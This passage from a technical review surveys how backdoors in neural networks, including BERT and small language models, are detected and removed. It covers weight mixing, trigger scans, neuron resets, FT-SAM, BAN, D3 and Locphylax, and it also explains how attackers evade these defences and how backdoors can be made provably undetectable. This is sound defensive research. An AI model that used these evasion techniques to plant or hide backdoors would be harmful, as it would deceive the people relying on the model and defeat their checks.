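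The defender keeps a random share of the received model's remaining weights, resets the others to BERT's original values and fine-tunes the mixture on the 64 examples. Zhang and colleagues increased the share until clean accuracy passed a threshold. On SST-2, keeping 10% to 30% of the weights was enough to pass the 89% threshold. Fine-tuning the original BERT on the same 64 examples gave only 76% accuracy, so the received weights were still useful.

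The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on SST-2. This pruning removes individual weights instead of dormant units, and it also ends with clean fine-tuning.

| Backdoor | Pruning | Pruning and E-PUR | Mixing | Mixing and E-PUR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word, plain poisoning | 100% | 100% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Rare word, embedding surgery | 100% | 9.2% | 11.7% | 14.6% |
| Sentence, plain poisoning | 100% | 100% | 37.6% | 17.8% |

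Adding E-PUR to pruning helped only when the attacker had edited the trigger's row directly. After plain poisoning, the rare-word backdoor still worked every time, even after the defender reset the 200 most suspicious rows. The trigger's high score suggests that its row was among them. If so, the later layers had learned to respond to the word's original row.

Mixing alone was weakest against Yang and colleagues' single-row backdoor, which still had an ASR of 44.6%. The defender had kept about 40% of the weights, and therefore about 40% of the numbers in the trigger's row. E-PUR reduced the ASR to 14.3%, which suggests that little of the backdoor remained, because a classifier with 89% accuracy mislabels about one review in nine even without a trigger. Two older defences that screen incoming texts for triggers left the ASR at 100%.

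Across seven attacks, mixing with E-PUR reduced the average ASR to 16.6% on SST-2, 17.9% on IMDb and 12.0% on Amazon reviews, and lowered clean accuracy by about two points. It also reduced the ASR of a backdoor triggered by sentence structure from 97.5% to 22.1%. That backdoor has no trigger word for E-PUR to find, so the mixing probably accounts for most of that reduction.

The defence was much less reliable on tasks that compare two sentences. When the task was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, one sentence-triggered backdoor kept an ASR of 88.7%. With 512 clean examples instead of 64, the ASR fell to 37.8%, but clean accuracy was about nine points lower than before the defence. In one difficult case, the ASR stayed above 70% whatever share of weights the defender kept. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in such cases no mixture of the original and backdoored weights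 has both high clean accuracy and a low ASR.

If an attacker expects E-PUR, they can train the backdoor while keeping the trigger's row close to its original value. Against the full defence, such a backdoor had an ASR of 21.9% on SST-2 and 32.5% on a sentence-pair task. When the defence kept the most-changed weights instead of a random selection, the ASR was about 60% on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues argue that random selection is harder for an attacker to prepare for.

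*Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) applies a similar idea during training. If a defender trains only the embedding layer on poisoned data, the rows for trigger tokens become clearly different from the rest, so the defender can find them and remove their effect. The method needs the poisoned data, so it can't help a user who has only the finished model. It is still unclear how well it works on more advanced language models.

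### Reading a trigger from the transformer weights

E-PUR has nothing to measure if the attacker never changes the embedding table. Khilar therefore kept the table frozen and looked for traces of the trigger in later weights. The models answered questions about capital cities, and a trigger phrase made them agree with any answer the user suggested, right or wrong.

If training has taught a model to watch for a token, the matrices that read that token in the early layers should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. Khilar measures this with

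salience = average length of Δ*W* *x*

where Δ*W* is the weight difference for one matrix and *x* is the vector that the token produces as that matrix's input. The average covers the matrices through which a token enters the attention or feed-forward part of one layer. To obtain *x*, the defender runs the trusted base model on the token after five neutral sentence openings. The defender never has to run the suspect model.

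Salience alone is a poor guide because some tokens have a high value in every fine-tuned version of the same base model. In two unrelated clean models, the values had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes the same measurement between pairs of clean fine-tuned models and computes

score = (salience − clean average) / clean standard deviation

If "the" has a salience of 8, with a clean average of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, its standardised score is 0.5. A trigger token with a salience of only 3 scores 10 if its clean average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.2. Khilar tested three backdoored models both ways and found the trigger in all of them using the standardised score, but in none using raw salience. The method needs at least five clean models plus a clean reference, all fine-tuned from the same base, but they don't have to share the suspect model's task.

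The method samples every other layer among the first nine, keeps each token's highest score, and returns the highest-scoring token that is a word or part of a word. Khilar counted a success only if this token belonged to the trigger phrase. In one case, the method correctly picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The table shows results for two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

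| Attacker's training | Trigger token named |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 14 |
| First six layers frozen | 12 of 14 |
| First thirteen layers frozen | 4 of 8 |
| First thirteen layers frozen and disguised | 0 of 16 |
| Training aimed at the statistic | 0 of 2 |

Freezing the first six layers left a trace in later layers, which the scan covered. Khilar has no fix for the disguised models or for training aimed at the statistic. The backdoors trained against the statistic still worked 100% of the time, with no loss of clean accuracy. Khilar repeated this test at four strengths, and in all eight models the trigger still ranked first in at least one scanned location. Reporting about ten candidates instead of one would have found the trigger, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause in clean models.

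Defenders can find this trace and still fail to repair the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the ASR was still 97%, so other weights could evidently carry the rule. In further tests on three models, the backdoor failed only after Khilar had reset the first 7, 9 or 15 layers. The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. In one such model, the method still ranked the backdoor's trigger first.

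Defenders who know the trigger can also use it to edit the model or filter prompts. Khilar edited the first six layers of 17 backdoored models so that they no longer responded to the direction representing the recovered token. The average ASR fell from 100% to 14%, compared with 65% when the edit used a random token and 99% after one epoch of clean fine-tuning. Deleting the recovered token from prompts worked about as well as the edit. In a comparison on six backdoors, deletion left an average ASR of 5% and the edit left 10%, and only the edit reduced clean accuracy. However, the edit stays with the model when somebody redistributes it.

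These results come from one synthetic task, with triggers in 12.5% of the training examples and no model above about half a billion parameters. It is unclear whether the method would work on a large model with a subtler backdoor.

Deciding whether a LoRA adapter contains a backdoor is an easier problem. An adapter's added matrix *BA* is already a weight difference, so the defender doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) summarises each adapter's changes to the attention matrices in 20 numbers. A simple classifier trained on these numbers separated clean from backdoored adapters with 100% accuracy on models of 2 to 3 billion parameters from three families. The classifier doesn't identify the trigger, and it needs examples of backdoored adapters to learn from.

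In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the size of *BA* alone perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. But Khilar cites a test across model sizes in which this kind of detector did much worse at 7 billion. It rated a random backdoored adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

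### Resetting suspicious neurons

Defenders of image classifiers can look for backdoor neurons without a trusted reference. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, start by making a copy of the model worse. They train it to increase its loss on clean images until its accuracy falls to about 10%, which is chance level for ten classes. They call this clean unlearning. For each neuron, they then add up the absolute changes in its weights:

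neuron weight change = sum of |weight after unlearning − weight before|

Because the researchers knew the trigger, they could also unlearn the backdoor itself by increasing the loss on triggered images. The neurons that changed most during this tended to be the same ones that changed most in clean unlearning. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can therefore use clean unlearning to rank neurons. The researchers also directly measured which neurons the trigger affected most. The clean-unlearning ranking matched that measurement more closely than four earlier methods did, including the activity ranking from *Fine-Pruning*.

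The defender then returns to the original backdoored model, selects the 15% of neurons with the largest changes, and sets the most-changed 70% of their weights to zero. Finally, the defender fine-tunes the model on clean data with

training loss = clean loss + λ × length of its gradient

The added term discourages large gradients. Lin and colleagues included it because neurons in backdoored models had larger gradients than those in clean models during clean unlearning.

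These measurements are compatible with the idea that backdoor parameters get little gradient from clean data, because Lin and colleagues took them while deliberately increasing the clean loss, which makes gradients larger. They also found that the neurons with the largest weight changes tended to respond to clean images as well as triggered ones. A neuron that is off on every clean image gets no gradient whether training lowers the loss or raises it, so clean unlearning would miss it unless changes in earlier layers switched it on. Pruning is better suited to that kind of backdoor. The handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues, which have nearly dormant units, would be a useful test, but Lin and colleagues did not include them among their eight attacks.

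The table shows averages over those eight attacks on CIFAR-10, where the defender had 5% of the training data.

| Defence | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 34.8% | 92.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 54.7% | 91.8% |
| Resetting neurons, then fine-tuning | 2.2% | 91.7% |

The average for fine-tuning combines very different results. Fine-tuning cut the ASR to 1.5% for a simple patch trigger but only to 96.1% for a faint image blended into the whole picture. The neuron method cut it to 1.3% for the patch and 2.6% for the blended image. On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, the neuron method cut the average ASR over seven attacks from 99.2% to 1.0% and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

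In four attacks that Lin and colleagues examined more closely, setting the weights to zero removed the backdoor completely but reduced clean accuracy to between 81% and 83%. Ordinary fine-tuning restored the accuracy but raised the ASR to between 1.7% and 7.6%. When fine-tuning included the gradient penalty, the ASR was between 1.4% and 2.6%. The lowest figures may reflect ordinary mistakes, but the higher ones suggest that clean training can partly revive a damaged backdoor.

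The method worked less well when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the training data. Lin and colleagues suggest that a weaker backdoor's neurons change less during unlearning, which makes them harder to distinguish.

### Backdoors that provably escape detection

The searches above rely on a backdoor leaving a visible trace in the model's weights or answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a backdoor need not leave one. With their signature backdoor, a defender who can only query the model can't feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, so testing every word would be useless. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. It does not cover a defender who reads the weights and might notice the signature checker.

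Even a defender who has all the weights and the training data cannot detect their backdoor in random features. The attacker changes only the random numbers in the first layer, and distinguishing these from unaltered ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The result covers only networks with one hidden layer and defenders with limited computing power. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) bases a similar guarantee on the difficulty of detecting a sparse hidden pattern in high-dimensional data.

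Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, remove the limit on the defender's computing power. Their attacker chooses a secret vector **z** whose entries are all 1 or −1, then generates a random first-layer matrix **A** for which **Az** is almost zero. For any input **x**,

**A**(**x** + **z**) = **Ax** + **Az** ≈ **Ax**

so adding **z** changes the input substantially but barely changes the model's output. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, any test of the weights can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one with an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*), leaving aside constant and logarithmic factors. With a million inputs and *m* = 100, that is about 0.01. Without **z**, finding two inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions.

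The theorem requires a random first layer that stays frozen, so its guarantee no longer applies if a user fine-tunes that layer. The later layers can be trained as long as they neither stretch nor shrink differences between inputs too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor gives the attacker pairs of different inputs with nearly the same output, whereas the backdoors in the experiments above make the model produce an answer the attacker chose.

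Undetectable backdoors are not always powerful. Goldwasser and colleagues built one into a network of random Fourier features, but Bogdanov and colleagues point out that someone without the secret key can efficiently find inputs that fool this network even more effectively than inputs made with the key.

A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging its answers. This works if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker can change an input, and if the correct answers vary smoothly enough for the average to stay accurate. An attacker who can make larger changes unnoticed can still use the backdoor.

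These impossibility results concern attackers who construct weights or choose the random numbers behind them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) instead considers attackers who install the trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned training data. It proves that a defender can learn the rule from examples, as the training procedure did, given the model's weights and as many labelled observations of triggers as the attacker used. In experiments on large language models, the defender could also recover every backdoor that was effective for the attacker. But someone who has only downloaded a model usually has no labelled triggers to learn from, and the proof doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly, as in embedding surgery.

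## Can fine-tuning be changed so that it reaches the backdoor?

A defender who can't find the backdoor's parameters can instead change the fine-tuning so that it disturbs more of the model. Several such methods have cut the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100% to below 10% with little loss of clean accuracy. But most of the tests used ordinary backdoors, and some of the methods, judging by their formulas, would not directly move a parameter whose clean gradient is exactly zero.

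### Training harder on clean data

The simplest change is to raise the learning rate. A higher rate can't move a parameter whose gradient is exactly zero, but it moves nearly dormant units and the rest of the trigger pathway further. In the earlier example, 10,000 full-sized steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ cut the unit's contribution from 10 to 7.7. At 10⁻⁴, the same number of steps would cut it to zero. This reduction is an upper estimate because real steps seldom all point the same way. A rate this high can also damage clean accuracy.

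Super-fine-tuning, the method in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, varies the learning rate to limit this damage. The rate rises towards preset maximums, which should quickly remove the model's response to the trigger, and falls towards a base rate, which should preserve its clean accuracy.

Weight decay shrinks even parameters that receive no gradient, but in AdamW it is very weak at fine-tuning learning rates. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, halving an unseen token's embedding row in 10,000 steps would take a weight decay coefficient of about 3.5, which is 350 times PyTorch's default. That setting would also shrink every other parameter that the user's data don't use, including the embedding rows of uncommon words that the model handles properly. The older form of weight decay, which adds the decay term to the gradient, could erase an unseen row within a few thousand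 steps under Adam, but with the same side effect. Confirming these estimates would require an experiment that varies only weight decay.

A defender can also supply the missing gradient by inserting random words into the labelled reviews, so that they cover more of the vocabulary. With 20 random words per review and a vocabulary of 30,000, each word would appear once on average in 1,500 reviews and 30 times in 45,000. About half of the reviews containing the trigger would have a correct label other than the attacker's target. On those reviews, the backdoor would cause a mistake and produce a large gradient along the whole trigger pathway. In the worked example, a few dozen such mistakes seriously weakened the backdoor.

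This would be practical for single-word triggers, although the random words might make the reviews harder to classify. It would be much less practical for triggers that need two words. There are about 450 million pairs, and 20 random words in a review cover only 190 of them, so including every pair once would take about 2.4 million reviews. Adding random words would not cover triggers based on sentence structure.

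Adding more clean data is less reliable, because the extra examples may still not resemble the trigger. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on different shares of the clean CIFAR-10 training set. The table shows the ASR after fine-tuning for four of their ten attacks.

| Attack | No defence | 1% of clean data | 5% | 10% |
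|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger that varies with the image | 98.4% | 69.5% | 65.9% | 10.4% |
| Picture blended into the image | 97.7% | 88.0% | 82.2% | 77.2% |
| Low-frequency pattern | 99.1% | 98.9% | 93.9% | 69.2% |
| Trojan attack | 100% | 99.7% | 35.5% | 99.6% |

More data usually helped, but the blended backdoor was still strong with 5,000 clean images, and the result for the Trojan attack was erratic.

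### Perturbing the weights during training

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could defeat their defence by supplying a backdoored model close to a local minimum of the clean loss. They suggested adding noise to the parameters before fine-tuning, which might move the model away from that minimum. Later methods apply a perturbation at every training step and choose it to do as much harm as possible.

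Zhu and colleagues first examined why ordinary fine-tuning had left the blended backdoor at 82.2%. They ranked the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer by how differently they responded to clean and triggered images. Fine-tuning for 100 epochs hardly changed the size of most neurons' weights. In the first batch, all the neurons had very small gradients, and those most involved in the backdoor had gradients about as small as the others'.

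This measurement supports the explanation that a well-trained model has little left to learn from clean data, rather than the idea that clean data miss the backdoor's neurons in particular. But it covers only one layer, one batch and one attack.

Their method, FT-SAM, is based on sharpness-aware minimisation, a training technique that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the clean loss, computes the gradient there and applies that gradient to the original weights. The objective is

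minimise the largest value of *L*(*w* + *r*) over all allowed perturbations *r*

where *L* is the clean loss and *w* stands for all the weights. For weight *i*, the perturbation is approximately

*r*ᵢ = ρ × *w*ᵢ² × *g*ᵢ / (length of the vector with entries *w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ)

where *g*ᵢ is the weight's clean gradient and ρ sets the overall size. If two weights have the same gradient and one is three times as large, its perturbation is nine times as large. Zhu and colleagues chose this scaling because neurons with large weights tended to be the ones involved in the backdoor. Under FT-SAM, those neurons also got the larger gradients.

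On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the clean training data, FT-SAM cut the average ASR over ten attacks from 95.7% to 2.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 38.8%. FT-SAM also raised average clean accuracy slightly, from 91.2% to 92.1%. On Tiny ImageNet, it cut the average ASR over eight attacks from 89.6% to 1.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 56.4% to 52.2%.

Pruning before fine-tuning didn't always help. FT-SAM alone reduced the ASR of a backdoor planted without changing any labels to 3.5%, but when Zhu and colleagues pruned the least active neurons before using FT-SAM, the ASR was still 33.8%.

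FT-SAM doesn't perturb the weights of a fully dormant unit, because in the formula *r*ᵢ is zero whenever *g*ᵢ is zero. It can reach them only if changes in earlier layers switch the unit on for some clean input. An unseen token's embedding row gets no perturbation and no gradient, whatever happens to the other weights. FT-SAM could still disable a backdoor in that row by changing how later layers respond to it.

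### Noise that multiplies each neuron's weights

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, perturb neurons in a different way. They multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights by one factor and its bias by another, and search for the factors that raise the clean loss most. They then fine-tune the original weights with

training loss = clean loss + 0.5 × clean loss under the noise

The search starts from random factors, so even a neuron with no gradient can get some noise. Whether this wakes a dormant unit depends on how close the unit is to switching on. Take the unit from the worked example, with a trigger weight of 4 and a bias of −2, and let the factors range from 0.7 to 1.3, the limit that Xu and colleagues use to detect backdoors on CIFAR-10. If a clean input gives a trigger feature of 0.4, the unit's total is normally −0.4. With the most favourable noise it becomes

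4 × 1.3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.7 = 0.68

and the unit switches on. If the trigger feature is 0, the total can rise only from −2 to −1.4, so the unit stays off and its weights still get no gradient. An attacker who keeps clean inputs far enough below the threshold would be safe from this noise, unless it also changed the feature itself.

BAN cut the average ASR of five CIFAR-10 backdoors from 99.3% to 2.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.4%. Ordinary fine-tuning with the same settings left an average ASR of 38.8%. It brought three of the backdoors below 5% but left the other two, a small patch and a blended pattern, at 87.8% and almost 100%. Adding the noise lowered those two to 2.0% and 4.1%.

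On two larger datasets, Xu and colleagues tested BAN's repair only on the three kinds of backdoor that ordinary fine-tuning also removed, so those results provide little evidence about harder cases. BAN was weaker on a vision transformer, where the blended backdoor still had an ASR of 26.2% and clean accuracy fell from 85.5% to 79.2%.

The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning also depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs. Xu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 for 25 epochs, and the patch backdoor survived. Zhu and colleagues used 0.01 for 100 epochs, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced a similar backdoor's ASR to 1.7%. The models and the shares of poisoned data also differed, so the training settings may not fully explain the difference. In BAN, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.02 lowered one backdoor's ASR only from 2.9% to 1.9%, and it reduced clean accuracy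 by 3.5 points.

Weight decay probably didn't cause BAN's success. If each batch had 128 images, a weight with no gradient would have shrunk by only about 1% over the whole run, even allowing for momentum.

### Pushing the model away from its received weights

If ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights in a useful direction but stops too early, a defender could make it go further. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tested this by drawing a straight line from the received weights through the fine-tuned ones:

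weights at *t* = received weights + *t* × (fine-tuned weights − received weights)

At *t* = 1 the model is the fine-tuned one, and at *t* = 2 every weight has moved twice as far. They tried this with four image backdoors and fine-tuned on all the clean data available so that a shortage of data couldn't explain the result. The backdoor loss stayed low between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 for three of the four. Beyond *t* = 1 it rose substantially and the ASR fell, while the clean loss changed little.

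Doubling the change that fine-tuning made to a weight has no effect if the weight didn't change. The weights whose movement broke these backdoors must therefore have moved during ordinary fine-tuning, presumably because clean data gave them a gradient. This is evidence that the backdoors survived ordinary fine-tuning because the weights stayed in a flat region of the backdoor loss, not because they lacked gradients.

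Wei and colleagues' explanation is that the backdoor loss is at a minimum in the received model, so it grows roughly with the square of *t*. At *t* = 2, the increase should be about four times that at *t* = 1. Under their argument, though, the curvature can still be zero in some directions, and moving along those would barely change the backdoor loss.

Their method, D3, makes distance part of the objective:

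training loss = −distance from the received weights + 10 × max(0, clean loss − 0.1)

While the clean loss is below 0.1, D3 optimizes only the distance, so training doesn't stall when the model already fits the clean data. D3 measures distance only in the linear layers, to limit overfitting. It also limits the total size of those layers' weights, because otherwise training could increase the distance just by scaling them up, which may not change the model's answers.

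The distance term pushes each weight in proportion to how far that weight has already moved, so a weight still at its received value gets no push. The limit on total size can start such a weight moving, because if other weights in the layer grow, the method shrinks the whole layer to compensate. The distance term then pushes the shrunken weight further. Neither the distance term nor the size limit acts directly on embedding rows or convolutional layers. But a trigger still has to act through the output layer, so changes to that layer may disable a backdoor even if its parameters in earlier layers stay the same.

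D3 cut the ASR of the blended backdoor on CIFAR-10 from 99.9% to 0.2%, compared with 96.1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.6% after FT-SAM. Clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. With 2,500 artificially generated images in place of real ones, D3 still reduced the ASR of three backdoors to at most 1.1%.

Wei and colleagues then simulated an attacker who prepares for D3 by training the backdoor into a flatter region. The table shows the ASR for the flattest version they tried.

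| Backdoor | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 95.6% | 71.2% | 54.8% | 1.2% |
| Blended picture | 99.8% | 82.2% | 91.9% | 2.7% |
| Slight warping | 96.1% | 21.4% | 18.9% | 1.5% |

Clean accuracy stayed around 91% to 92% in all these tests. FT-SAM did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the blended backdoor, perhaps because the attacker had already trained that backdoor to withstand perturbations similar to FT-SAM's.

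D3's results depend on how much clean loss the defender accepts. Increasing the weight on clean loss from 10 to 40 improved the accuracy of the model with the blended backdoor by only half a point, but it raised the ASR from 0.2% to 23.4%. D3 also lost more accuracy when it had less clean data.

### Implanting a trigger that the defender knows

Training on triggered inputs with correct answers gives the trigger pathway a direct gradient, but the defender usually doesn't know the trigger. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a method called Locphylax, which uses triggers they choose themselves as stand-ins. They first implant two backdoors that make the language model reply with a meaningless stock phrase, adding a loss term that pulls the final-layer vectors for the two known triggers together. They then train the model to answer normally when either of these triggers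 is present.

The method works if the attacker's trigger shares part of its pathway with the triggers the defender implanted. Lin and colleagues found that, after the first stage, the attacker's trigger also tended to produce the defender's stock phrase, and its final-layer vectors lay close to those of the implanted triggers. Correcting the model's response to the implanted triggers could then also correct its response to the attacker's.

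The earlier formula for an output layer shows why this gives a gradient where clean data give almost none. One training step changes the answer to the attacker's input in proportion to (*p* − *y*) × (*h* · *v*), where *h* is the vector for the training example and *v* is the vector for the attacker's input. On a clean example, *p* − *y* is close to zero because the model is already right, and *h* · *v* may be small too. On an example with an implanted trigger, the model starts with the wrong answer, so *p* − *y* has a magnitude close to 1, and *h* · *v* is large if the two vectors have moved closer together.

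The gradient reaches the shared parameters, but the input embedding row of the attacker's token gets no gradient if the token doesn't appear in the data. Locphylax therefore has to break the pathway after the embedding. A backdoor with a completely separate pathway might survive.

Lin and colleagues also tested which attention heads the backdoors needed. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker's backdoor at first depended most on heads in layer 18. After the implanting stage, it depended most on heads in layer 4, as the new triggers did. Disabling a single head in the most important layer reduced the attacker's success by about 40% before implanting and by about 94% afterwards. These results are better evidence of a shared pathway than the two-dimensional plots of the vectors, which can distort distances.

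They attacked three language models, using a rare word, a phrase or a paragraph as the trigger. Each trigger made the model add one word to the start of an otherwise normal answer. The table shows the average ASR for the three triggers.

| Model | No defence | Clean fine-tuning | Fine-mixing | Locphylax | Clean accuracy before → after Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.6% | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 93.5% → 94.6% |
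| Llama-3-8B | 94.3% | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% | 95.1% → 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% | 94.3% → 94.4% |

Locphylax did better on average than fine-mixing, and it doesn't need the clean original model. It reduced the rare-word backdoor's ASR to between 0.6% and 8.3%. Clean fine-tuning left that ASR at 78.6% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, but cut it from 90.2% to 1.6% in Mistral. The paragraph trigger, which consisted mostly of ordinary words, stayed at 100% in Mistral. This is the opposite of what we would expect if backdoors survived because their triggers used rare tokens.

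The method also worked on backdoors that attackers planted by editing weights directly or by corrupting the human feedback used in training, reducing their ASR to at most 8.3%. It was weaker against a trigger based on sentence structure, which still had an ASR of 23.1% in Llama. Lin and colleagues tested only text models, so it is unknown whether backdoors in models that also process images or sound would gather in the same way.

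### Backdoors designed to resist repair

FT-SAM, BAN and D3 weren't tested on any backdoor deliberately placed in low-gradient parameters, such as a single embedding row or units with guard biases. The attacks chosen as especially difficult tests of BAN make the model's internal vectors for clean and triggered inputs hard to tell apart, which doesn't require small gradients. D3's hardest test concerned flatness. Locphylax's tests came closest because they included rare-word triggers and direct weight edits, but Lin and colleagues didn't measure whether clean data gave the altered parameters a gradient.

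*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Grond, a newer image attack that spreads its backdoor over many neurons instead of relying on a dormant unit. It does this by repeatedly pruning the neurons most sensitive to the trigger while it trains the backdoor. Grond held up better than twelve other attacks in tests against four pruning defences and five based on fine-tuning, including FT-SAM. FT-SAM perturbs large weights most, so it has less effect on a backdoor without unusually prominent neurons. Grond can therefore survive fine-tuning even when clean gradients reach its weights.

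Spreading the backdoor out can make it less effective. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) compared ten attacks, including Grond, which spreads its backdoor out. Even at the higher of two poisoning rates, Grond's ASR was 92.9% on CIFAR-10 but only 58.7% on a similar dataset with 100 classes. DFBA, which writes a backdoor into one channel per layer without using any training data, had an ASR of 100% on all four datasets. Such a narrow backdoor would be a useful test for FT-SAM, BAN and D3, especially if researchers also measured the clean gradient along its path.

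### When a low attack success rate is misleading

The ASR can fall without the model returning to normal. Suppose a trigger makes a chatbot refuse every request with one fixed sentence. If the chatbot refuses in slightly different words after the repair, a test for the exact sentence gives an ASR of 0%, even though the trigger still causes refusals.

In Locphylax's first stage, the defender's stock phrase replaces the attacker's output, so the ASR for the original behaviour falls even though the answer is useless. Only the second stage teaches the model to answer properly. Lin and colleagues give examples of triggered prompts that get normal answers again, but in their main results they report accuracy only on clean inputs.

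The results also depend on how researchers detect the attacker's behaviour. For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, Lin and colleagues count an attack as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Nonsense would therefore count as a success, and an answer that apologises before giving dangerous instructions would count as a failure.

Image studies have a similar blind spot. Zhu and colleagues, and later Wei and colleagues, combine the two usual measures into one score:

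score = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

where a rise in either counts as zero. If a defence cuts the ASR from 96% to 2% and leaves clean accuracy at 92%, the score is 0.97 out of 1. The same score would result whether the classifier now recognised 90% of triggered images correctly or only 40%, with the rest going to wrong classes other than the attacker's.

A more informative test would give the repaired model each input with and without the trigger and score the quality of both answers. If the model answers 90% of clean inputs correctly but only 45% of triggered ones, the repair has restored about half of its normal performance on triggered inputs, however low the ASR is. Comparing it with a model that never had the backdoor would show how much of the remaining loss comes from the trigger text or pattern itself.
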